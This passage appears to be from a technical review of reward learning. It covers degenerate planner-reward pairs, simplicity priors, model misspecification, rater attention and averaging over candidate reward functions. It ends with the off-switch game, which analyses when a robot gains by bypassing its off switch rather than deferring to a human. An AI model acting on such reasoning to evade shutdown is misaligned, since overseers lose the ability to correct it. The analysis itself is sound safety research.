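Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs are simple, although they all look contrived. This matters because impossibility results of this kind usually disappear once the learner prefers simple hypotheses. They measure an object's complexity $K$ by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A simplicity prior gives more probability to objects with shorter programs, and in a common version each extra bit halves the probability.

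Take any compatible pair, including the simplest one. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into a planner that ignores its input, and adding a reward of zero completes the indifferent pair. To get the greedy pair, write a reward function that runs the policy and returns 1 if an action matches and 0 if it doesn't, then add a planner that picks the action with the largest reward. That planner needs little more than a loop over the actions. Negating both parts gives the anti-greedy pair. If none of these constructions adds more than $c$ bits, then

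$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every compatible pair $(p, R)$, and the same holds for the other two. All three degenerate pairs are therefore within $c$ bits of the simplest compatible pair. This is Proposition 7. Proposition 8 states that

$$|K(-p, -R) - K(p, R)| \le c.$$

It holds in both directions because negating both parts twice restores the original pair.

The proofs of both propositions hold only for programming languages in which the constructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a language "reasonable" and acknowledge that in a language designed for the purpose, the string "0" could stand for the correct pair while every other pair needed an extremely long string. Switching languages changes all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. This is little help in practice, since a designer who picks a language because it favours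 the correct pair must already know that pair.

The size of $c$ matters more. If each bit halves the probability, two pairs that differ by 10 bits differ in probability by a factor of about 1,000. Pairs of "comparable complexity" can therefore have very different probabilities, and a simplicity prior could strongly favour $R$ over $-R$ merely because writing two minus signs takes extra code. People dismiss Armstrong's theory of invisible angels for much the same reason. The same NIPS reviewer pointed out that the constant in the submitted draft could be large and asked for an upper bound. But observing more behaviour will never increase whatever advantage the prior gives to $R$.

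Armstrong and Mindermann argue for a stronger claim, Conjecture 9, but do not prove it. They conjecture that the "reasonable" pair, the one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum complexity. If so, a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate pairs.

They argue in part that a reasonable pair contains a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment on *anchoring*, having people think about the last digits of their social security number changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how large this effect is in each situation, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Two of them imply that people never make mistakes, and the third implies that people make the largest possible mistake at every step.

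This doesn't establish the conjecture, because the policy contains most of the same detail. A full description of what people would pay for chocolate after thinking of a number already includes the size of the anchoring effect. If people work by combining a planner with a reward function, the shortest program that generates their behaviour might consist of those two parts, and the reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the policy.

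The policy does not specify whether the effect is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's better argument here is that judgements about what counts as a mistake vary. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways. In a study of the Allais paradox, a classic puzzle about choices between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. If the judgement depends on who makes it and when, a program has to include information about that person as well as about the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one. This suggests that the reasonable pair needs extra bits, but does not establish how many.

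If the conjecture is false, the reasonable pair's advantage over each degenerate pair is still at most $c$ bits, by Proposition 7. It is therefore unknown whether simplicity favours the wrong pairs or gives limited support to the right one. After reading the reply to the reviews, the reviewer who had called the assumption unjustified found the explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

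Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't help much. If it also counts running time, the indifferent pair stays simple, because running it takes about as long as running the policy. The same holds for the other two degenerate pairs if planners may read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a new pair could use the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy one in the rest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) questions the approach more generally, because it is not evident why simplicity, however defined, should matter for choosing a policy.

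Another NIPS reviewer complained that the paper had no experiments with people, and noted that existing methods perform well even though they don't recover the true reward. Christiano's distinction addresses part of this. A method that performs well at a task an expert has demonstrated has been shown to imitate the expert, and imitation doesn't require deciding what the expert does wrong.

### Looking inside the head

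Examining the person's brain as well as their behaviour might not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want the money, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites here. She calls, which ends the hand. Either she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she wants Bob to win and has judged from his confidence that he probably will.

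Now suppose we can read the program Alice is running. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. The program seems to reveal what she wants, but this relies on names like "probability of winning" accurately describing the variables, and neurons have no such names.

*Learning human preferences* distinguishes between "black-box" knowledge of an agent, its full input–output behaviour, and "white-box" knowledge of its internal mechanisms. In a comment on one of Armstrong's posts, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the human brain wouldn't help unless we also had a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Brain data could still rule out many planners. The indifferent planner, for example, is a poor description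 of a brain that visibly compares options before choosing. But calling a process a comparison of options is an interpretation, which needs support from something other than more brain data.

Asking people what they want has the same limitation. A complete policy includes what Vera would say if someone asked her about her commute, and the indifferent planner reproduces that answer too. Her answer is evidence about her reward function only if we assume she is sincere and knows herself fairly well. Both assumptions are sensible, but people's assessments of their own rationality change with their history and with how the question is worded.

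### Normative assumptions

Yet people judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. The impossibility result applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these priors *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They hope a small set of these assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

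Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested whether a machine could learn the planner that way. They illustrate the danger of assuming the wrong bias with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, but a system that assumed a bias towards short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy starting again.

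The experiments used simulated people moving around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had a positive or negative reward. One simulated person was optimal and five had biases, such as discounting the future inconsistently, looking only a few steps ahead or being overconfident about where a move would lead. Another six were noisy versions of these. A neural network represented the planner. Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that each person plans in the same way in similar environments, and they compared two further assumptions. In the first version, the learner was given the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, which it used to learn the planner before inferring the rewards in the rest. In the second, it was given no rewards, and the researchers assumed that people are close to optimal. They trained the network to plan optimally and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together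 to fit the behaviour.

The table shows how much of the maximum possible reward an agent could get by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over the six simulated people in each group.

| Planner used to infer the rewards | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, assuming optimality | 96% | 48% |
| Network, assuming optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
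| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, started at optimality and then adjusted | 87% | 86% |
| Network, learned without known rewards or a starting point | 3% | 3% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner beats assuming the wrong one, but that the inaccuracy of neural networks as planners outweighs this benefit. Their results support this conclusion only for people without noise. For an optimal person, the exact calculation got 98% of the reward, compared with 86% to 89% for the learned planners. For noisy people, it did much worse than the learned planners, and for two of the six it got less than 10%.

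The last row comes close to an experimental demonstration of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without a starting point or known rewards, the network inferred rewards that were nearly worthless, yet it predicted actions better than any other version for all twelve people. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started at optimality. It got the same 2.6% of the reward whichever person it had watched, as expected if the planner accounted for almost all of the behaviour and the reward for almost none. A developer who chose the model that best predicted people's actions would therefore have chosen one with a nearly worthless inferred reward.

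These were simple simulations, and assuming that a real person has the same biases in every task is a strong assumption. The researchers also set the known rewards in the simulations, but with a real person, someone would have to judge what that person wants in 7,000 tasks before the learning could begin.

Biases can help an observer who knows about them infer a person's rewards. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so their behaviour gives no information about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it is.

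### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

In practice, most reward learning uses a fixed model of the person, such as Boltzmann rationality, and assumes that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far a person's policy can depart from each of the standard models before the inferences about the reward become faulty. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the resulting errors, including those from assuming the wrong discount factor, and concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

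The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 illustrates why. Someone who picks the better of two options 99.9% of the time seems to value it 6.9 more than the other, while someone who picks it 99.99% of the time seems to value it 9.2 more. A model that misjudges the rate of mistakes by less than 0.1 percentage points can therefore misjudge the difference in value by 2.3, and this error has no upper limit as choices approach certainty.

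*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also proves that arbitrarily small errors in the human model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but it gives reason for more optimism about typical cases. Under additional assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In experiments with several biases and environments, the inferred reward consistently improved as the model became more accurate. However, one of the assumptions sets aside the ambiguity in identifying the reward. The result is therefore useful to someone who already has roughly the right kind of planner, but it doesn't help to choose between $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$.

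A person's planner may also change as they learn. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers. Suppose only that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, eventually falls to zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by guessing that the latest choice is worth everything and the other options nothing. This guess has the same form as the greedy pair's reward function $R_\pi$ and is just as uninformative about how much the person likes anything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. For every method there is a learner of this kind for whom the average error in the inferred rewards never shrinks to zero. If the person instead becomes Boltzmann-rational over time,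 with a known β, an observer can recover the rewards by counting the person's choices, once a convention fixes the sum of the rewards.

False beliefs are part of the planner too. Vera may take the bus because she doesn't know about the cycle path. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that an agent's behaviour only partially determines its model of the world, including its rewards and its beliefs about cause and effect. The paper also derives which actions remain possible when the agent's environment changes.

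In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) ran studies with human participants to test whether they could influence people to express their preferences more as the assumed model predicts, rather than looking for a better model of people. This could make the answers easier to interpret, but it treats the developer's chosen model as the standard people should conform to.

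### Attention and defaults

The same problem affects comparisons if raters don't look equally carefully at every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the Bradley–Terry model with one in which the log odds of preferring answer $i$ to answer $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}(R_i - R_j).$$

$R_i - R_j$ is the difference in reward that the rater would find after careful thought. The nonnegative multiplier $\beta_{ij}$ measures how much attention the rater gives the pair. The *default* $\eta_{ij}$ is a tendency unrelated to the reward, such as picking whichever answer comes first.

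Suppose raters prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, or log odds of 1. All three rows of the following table explain this equally well.

| Difference in reward | Attention | Default | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In the last row, the answer that raters usually pick is the worse one. Xing's Proposition 3 makes the point general. Choose any rewards and any amounts of attention, and set

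$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(R_i - R_j).$$

The model then reproduces every choice probability exactly. Here the defaults play the same role as the indifferent planner, and any reward function fits. More labels, a larger reward model or a Bayesian prior cannot recover the rewards from such data alone, although a prior can make some reward functions more probable than others.

If we can assume that there are no defaults, we can learn from comparisons which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much. Any difference in reward with the right sign still fits, with $\beta_{ij} = \ell_{ij}/(R_i - R_j)$, but a difference with the wrong sign would need negative attention. An experiment that shows the answers in random order could remove some defaults, but not a liking for a familiar format that the person would overrule after careful thought.

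This matters most when raters split evenly, which can happen because two answers are equally good or because one has a serious flaw that almost nobody notices. A standard reward model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Even if we know how attentive the raters are, finding the better answer takes many votes when their attention $\beta$ is low. The number needed grows as $1/\beta^2$, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many votes.

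Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when most raters choose the better answer in every pair. Suppose careful thought would give answers A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious next to B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes ranks B above A. A developer could notice the problem by checking whether the reward gaps implied by the votes add up, which they don't here. But if raters' liking for short answers added a fixed bonus to each one, the gaps would still add up, and the reward model would learn the bonus.

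Xing ran the check on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After filtering, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models remained. The inconsistent part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce a share this large less than 1% of the time. A single score per model therefore can't explain the votes exactly. But the misfit is small, and combining different users and prompts could produce it even if every voter paid attention.

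Xing proposes recording how long raters take and how much effort they put into deliberating, to separate close calls from overlooked differences. In an earlier experiment that supports this, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while a single choice carried almost none. The effect of the same difference on people's choices varied sixfold between the least and most sensitive people.

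Bars are easier to judge than answers from a language model. Response times also need their own model, since a rater may answer quickly because the better answer is obvious or because they haven't read either. Xing also suggests changing how people evaluate, using forms of oversight that demonstrably draw attention to the differences that matter. If a tool pointed out a hidden flaw and the even split became a large majority, we would have good reason to think the raters had missed the flaw before. We would still be assuming that their judgement after using the tool is closer to what they want, and not just a response to the tool's emphasis.

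## When the remaining ambiguity changes the best action

Ambiguity about a reward function does no harm if every candidate that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues turned this observation into a test. As before, the function $f$ takes a reward function and returns the data an observer would have after unlimited observation. A second function $g$ takes a reward function and returns whatever someone wants to compute from it, such as the best policy in a particular environment. The ambiguity that $f$ leaves is harmless for $g$ if, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

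$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

The record of Vera's commute passes this test for booking tomorrow's trip, because the bus is the best choice under every candidate in the class that contains A and B. The record fails the test if the bus is punctual only half the time, because the bicycle is then best under A while the bus is still best under B. Her assistant then faces *decision-relevant* ambiguity, meaning that the best available action differs between candidates.

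If a data source passes the test, someone could in principle work out the answer from the data without choosing a reward function, because $g$ has only one value for each class. Some passes are therefore less impressive than they sound. For example, demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally are enough to compute an optimal policy because they already show one. A reward function is most useful in situations the demonstrations do not cover. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives the example of demonstrations collected in a simulator for a machine that will work in the real world.

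### Staying in the same environment

Skalse and colleagues found that most data sources narrow the reward enough to compute an optimal policy for the environment that produced the data. This holds for demonstrations under all three of their models of how people choose, and for comparisons with Boltzmann noise. Potential shaping and successor redistribution leave demonstrations unchanged, and some potential shaping leaves noisy comparisons of whole trajectories unchanged, but neither kind of change to the reward affects which policy is optimal.

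Comparisons without mistakes are the exception, because the ambiguity they leave can change the best action. They reveal the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than another, and a choice that involves chance depends on both. This is why Vera's ranking of single trips did not settle whether to book the bus. Without chance, the ranking would be enough, because an agent could aim for the best trajectory available from where it starts.

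The theorem assumes that people who always act optimally don't skip any of the options that tie for best. If they do skip some, the learner will rule those options out. Skalse and colleagues consider this a mild error because the learner still won't mistake a bad option for a good one.

An agent that cannot follow the optimal policy needs more information. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to get the order of all policies right, not just which one is best. Skalse and Abate, in their 2024 paper on misspecification, proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations therefore determine the whole ranking, while optimal ones almost never do.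 Suppose Vera can also take a taxi but always takes the bus. An assistant that cannot book buses would need to know whether she prefers the taxi or the bicycle, but it could not tell from her record. If she chose with Boltzmann noise, her occasional taxi and bicycle trips would show which she prefers.

### New transition probabilities

Suppose an action leads to outcome x or y with equal chance, and the alternative gives a reward of 1 for certain. Two reward functions fit the data.

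| Reward function | Outcome x | Outcome y | Average in training | If the action always leads to x | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In training, both reward functions favour the action by the same amount, so we can't tell them apart even from how often a person makes mistakes. If the environment then changes so that the action always leads to x, the first reward function still favours the action, but the second favours the alternative.

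Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 shows how little the training data say about the new situation. Write $r_x$ and $r_y$ for the two rewards and $q$ for the new probability of x. The data fix the average in training, and we can ask for any value $L$ we like after the change:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} r_x + \tfrac{1}{2} r_y = 2, \qquad q\, r_x + (1-q)\, r_y = L.$$

These two equations have a solution whenever $q$ differs from one half. Some reward function in the class therefore gives the action a value of a million after the change, and another gives it a value of minus a million. By the theorem, this holds simultaneously for every state-action pair whose transition probabilities have changed. The theorem applies to any data source that cannot detect successor redistribution, including anything an observer could compute from the exact values $Q^*(s,a)$.

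Skalse and Abate give an example in which two candidate reward functions become exact opposites when the environment changes. A robot moves around a slippery grid, where trying to go right takes it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other three directions work the same way. One reward function could give 1 for any of the three rightward moves. Another could give 2 for each diagonal move to the right and −1 for the straight one, which also averages 1. If both give the negative of these amounts for the corresponding leftward moves, each action on the slippery grid has the same expected reward under both functions. On a dry grid, where the robot always goes straight, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

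They also proved that a class always contains reward functions that rank policies as differently as possible in the new environment, however small the change in probabilities. A small change has this effect only when the rewards are enormous, so the result is usually less serious than it sounds. With rewards of −98 for x and 102 for y, raising the probability of x from 50% to 51% reduces the action's value to 0. Someone who knew that both rewards were between 0 and 4 could rule this out. The action would then be worth between 1.96 and 2.04, still better than the alternative under every remaining candidate. The alternative would be better under some candidates only if the probability of x rose above 75% or fell below 25%.

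A yes-or-no test does not distinguish a small loss from a large one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make this objection to Skalse and colleagues' framework in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and add that the condition is difficult to check except in simple cases. They restrict rewards to between 0 and 1 and measure how much someone could lose in the intended use because the data do not identify the reward. In the table above, when the action always leads to x, taking it loses 1 if the second reward function is true, and refusing it loses 3 if the first is true. Such figures can help someone judge whether more data would be worth collecting, but they depend on the limits chosen for the rewards.

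### What if the reward ignores the next state?

Theorem 4.2 requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, both rows of the table become the same function, which assigns 2 to the action, and successor redistribution disappears. This function still assigns 2 when the action always leads to x, so it is right only if the person does not care which outcome they get. Skalse and colleagues warn that this assumption may not be warranted.

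A modeller who thinks the person does care can treat x and y as states with their own rewards, but then the ambiguity returns. If the person has no choice to make in x or y, one reward function can assign 4 to x and 0 to y, and another can do the reverse. Both now depend only on state and action, and (ignoring discounting) the original action is still worth 2 on average under both. They differ by a kind of potential shaping that uses the average potential of the next state, calculated with the training probabilities. When those probabilities change, the shaping terms no longer cancel.

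Ordinary potential shaping uses the potential of the state that the person actually enters, so it remains harmless under any transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved that shaping and positive scaling are the only changes that preserve preferences over every lottery of trajectories from a given starting state.

The remaining ambiguity can change the best action when an agent plans with a new discount factor. Suppose a person can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, we can add 90 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract 100 from the reward for the next step without changing the total value of stopping, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With a discount factor of 0.8, the same changes make the stop look 10 better than it is, because 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10. With larger numbers, this error could outweigh everything else in the reward function.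 An observer who has seen behavior under only one discount factor therefore cannot safely plan with another. Cao and colleagues used the same effect to identify a reward by observing people with two different discount factors.

### People whose impatience changes

People may not have a constant discount factor. Psychologists often find that *hyperbolic* discounting describes people better. In its simplest form, a reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $1/(1+t)$, so the weight falls by half over the first step of delay and by a third over the second.

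Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, more than going home, but once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, less than going home. Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor for each further step, is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

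It is therefore no longer obvious what acting optimally means. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A *naive* agent expects to stick to its plan but reconsiders at every step, so it buys the membership and goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership. Adding Boltzmann noise turns each agent into a model of human behaviour.

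Suppose an observer knows that the person is naive and exactly how they discount. The following two reward functions still predict the same behaviour.

| Reward function | Buying | Exercising | Benefits afterwards | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Enjoys signing up | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Under both reward functions, buying at first seems better than going home by 1, but later going home seems better than exercising by 1. With β = 1, the person buys on 73% of occasions and then exercises on 27% of those. An assistant might treat the change of mind as a weakness to overcome and plan with a constant discount factor of 0.9. Under the first reward function, exercising is then worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, so the assistant should get the person to exercise. Under the second, exercising is worth −1, so the person should go home.

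Skalse and Abate proved that this problem arises for all three models. For every reward function, another predicts the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. This holds in almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, provided the person's discount on the next step differs from the planner's. If only the discounts on later steps differ, the problem still arises in some environments. They limited the number of steps because hyperbolic discounting can give an endless stream of rewards an infinite value. For the naive and sophisticated models, the equivalence classes consist of a modified form of potential shaping that depends on the environment. It has no simple formula, because the value of an option to these agents generally cannot be calculated from the values at the next step alone.

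These limits come from the data, so a better algorithm would not remove them. They do not apply to an assistant that only has to predict what the person will do next in the same environment. But an assistant meant to help people overcome their impatience would need other evidence about what they want.

### Acting on the average reward

An agent still has to act when its candidate reward functions disagree about the best action. According to Lazzati and Metelli's paper on robustness, most reward learning methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the data and treat it as the true one. A Bayesian agent can use all of the candidates. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a posterior probability distribution over reward functions. The agent usually then chooses the policy with the highest expected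 return under that distribution.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as well known that such an agent can replace its posterior by the average reward function, as long as it cannot learn more. The reason is that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards. Write $\eta^\pi(s,a,s')$ for the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes each step, $p_i$ for the probability of candidate $R_i$, and $J_i(\pi)$ for the expected return of π under that candidate. Then

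$$\sum_i p_i\, J_i(\pi) = \sum_i p_i \sum_{s,a,s'} \eta^\pi(s,a,s')\, R_i(s,a,s') = \sum_{s,a,s'} \eta^\pi(s,a,s')\, \bar{R}(s,a,s'),$$

where $\bar{R} = \sum_i p_i R_i$ is the average reward function. The right-hand side is the return that π would have if $\bar{R}$ were certainly true. Since this holds for every policy, the two agents rank all policies in the same way.

A has probability 5/7 and B has probability 2/7, so a bus that is punctual only half the time is worth about 5.9 on average. The bicycle is worth 7, so Vera's assistant books it. The 2/7 chance that Vera would rather take the bus lowers the bicycle's expected advantage but gives the assistant no reason to hesitate.

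The assistant would book the bus instead if the probability of A were below one third. Observing her usual commute cannot change the odds between A and B, so the prior alone determines which trip the assistant books.

The argument works because $\eta^\pi$ is the same whichever candidate is true. If the assistant can ask Vera and act on her answer, its actions will depend on what she really wants, so a single average can no longer replace the separate candidates. When the candidates share an optimal policy, that policy is also optimal under their average, whatever the weights.

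### The units of an unknown reward

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change the decisions of an agent that maximizes that function alone, but it can change them when the agent maximizes an average of it and other candidate reward functions.

Suppose an option is worth +10 compared with doing nothing under one candidate, which has a probability of 5/7, and −20 under another, which has a probability of 2/7. Its average value is

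$$\tfrac{5}{7} \times 10 + \tfrac{2}{7} \times (-20) = +\tfrac{10}{7},$$

so the agent should take it. Now halve every reward under the first candidate. This candidate recommends exactly the same policies as before, but the average becomes

$$\tfrac{5}{7} \times 5 + \tfrac{2}{7} \times (-20) = -\tfrac{15}{7},$$

and the agent should do nothing.

Several data sources do not determine the scale of the rewards, and neither does Boltzmann-rational behaviour if the observer does not know β. Vera's commute fits B with β = 1, but it also fits a version of B with rewards ten times as large and β = 0.1. With the original B, the assistant books the bicycle when the bus becomes unreliable, as before. With the scaled version, the bus is better by 10 under B and the bicycle is better by 2 under A, so the bus is better by 10/7 on average.

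A designer can settle the matter by convention, but different conventions lead to different decisions. Setting β = 1 for every candidate measures rewards against the noise in the person's choices, which makes sense only if the noise would be the same whatever they wanted. Another convention divides each reward function by the gap between its best and worst policies, which Skalse and Abate show is a suitable measure of size when comparing reward functions. In a choice between two options, this second convention turns the average into a vote weighted by probability. The option above would win by 5/7 to 2/7, even though the possible loss was twice as large as the possible gain.

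Treating all scales as equally likely does not work either. Lazzati and Metelli point out in their paper on centroids that the set of reward functions that fit a person's behaviour is unbounded, so it has no equally weighted average. A common remedy, which they trace to Ramachandran and Amir, is to give equal weight to every reward function whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this seemingly neutral prior favours some policies over others.

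The two-state world with a discount factor of 0.9 illustrates the bias. If we draw a reward for each of the four possible steps uniformly from −1 to 1, always going to state 1 and always going to state 2 are each optimal about 34% of the time. Moving at every step is optimal about 29% of the time, and staying put in both states only about 3%. An observer with this prior would therefore consider staying put very unlikely before seeing any behaviour.

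Lazzati and Metelli propose priors under which every deterministic policy is equally likely, and they derive formulas for the average of the reward functions that fit the data. Planning with this average gives the policy with the smallest average loss across those functions. The priors remove one arbitrary preference by replacing a neutral-looking assumption about rewards with one about behaviour, but they don't provide evidence about how much the person cares.

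Potential shaping does not cause this problem, because from a given starting state it changes the value of every policy by the same amount. If shaping adds 100 to the value of every policy under the first candidate, including the policy of doing nothing, all the averages rise by 500/7 and their order stays the same. This requires a fixed starting state, or a fixed probability for each possible starting state, because an agent that could choose where to start might pick a state just because shaping adds more value there.

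The following table sorts the kinds of ambiguity by the harm they can do to an agent that plans with the inferred reward.

| Effect on the agent's choices | Kind of ambiguity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless everywhere | Potential shaping | The discount factor stays the same; for averages, the agent cannot choose its starting state |
| Harmless only in the training environment | Successor redistribution; rewards for steps that cannot happen there; optimality-preserving transformations | For the last of these, the agent must be able to follow an optimal policy |
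| Harmless singly but not in averages | The scale of the rewards | Harmful only when the averaged candidates disagree about the best action |
| Harmful everywhere, even in training | Distances between outcomes that a person only ranks; sign-reversed rewards, when the planner is unknown | For the first of these, outcomes must depend on chance |

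## Whether the remaining uncertainty makes an agent defer

Averaging A and B is enough to determine what Vera's assistant should do only if the assistant cannot learn anything more before it acts. An off switch can let the assistant learn more, because whether a person presses the switch may depend on what they want.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a game between a human and a robot that is considering one action, worth $U$ to the human compared with doing nothing. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to get as much value for the human as possible. It moves first, and can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

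| Robot's move | Value if the human would allow the action | Value if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Wait | $U$ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Write $\pi(U)$ for the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

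A rational human allows the action if $U$ is at least zero and presses the switch otherwise. Let $G = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ be the expected gains from the action and $L = \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]$ the expected losses. Acting at once is worth $G - L$. Waiting is worth $G$, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Therefore

$$\Delta = G - \max\{G - L,\, 0\} = \min\{G,\, L\}.$$

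With a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad (Theorem 1 of the paper).

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, recounts Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

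The incentive to ask shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If Rob considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The next table assumes a rational human and a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10.

| Standard deviation of the robot's beliefs | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
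| 5 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 |

A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by waiting. By Corollary 1, waiting is then optimal only if the human is rational, and even then it only ties with the best alternative. If there is any chance that the human will wrongly stop a good action, the robot does better to act at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the theorem to a standard result about the value of information. In 1967, I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided the agent maximises expected value and is certain to update by Bayes' theorem. In the game, the human's choice gives the robot information about the sign of $U$. A shutdown caused by something unrelated to $U$, such as lightning, gives no such information. If something unrelated to $U$ allows the action with probability $q$, waiting is worth $q\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never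 more than the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0.

### People who make mistakes

A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge. To study less extreme cases, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human is Boltzmann-rational and that the robot's beliefs about $U$ are normal, with mean μ and variance σ². Their Theorem 2 then gives

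$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(\text{correction}).$$

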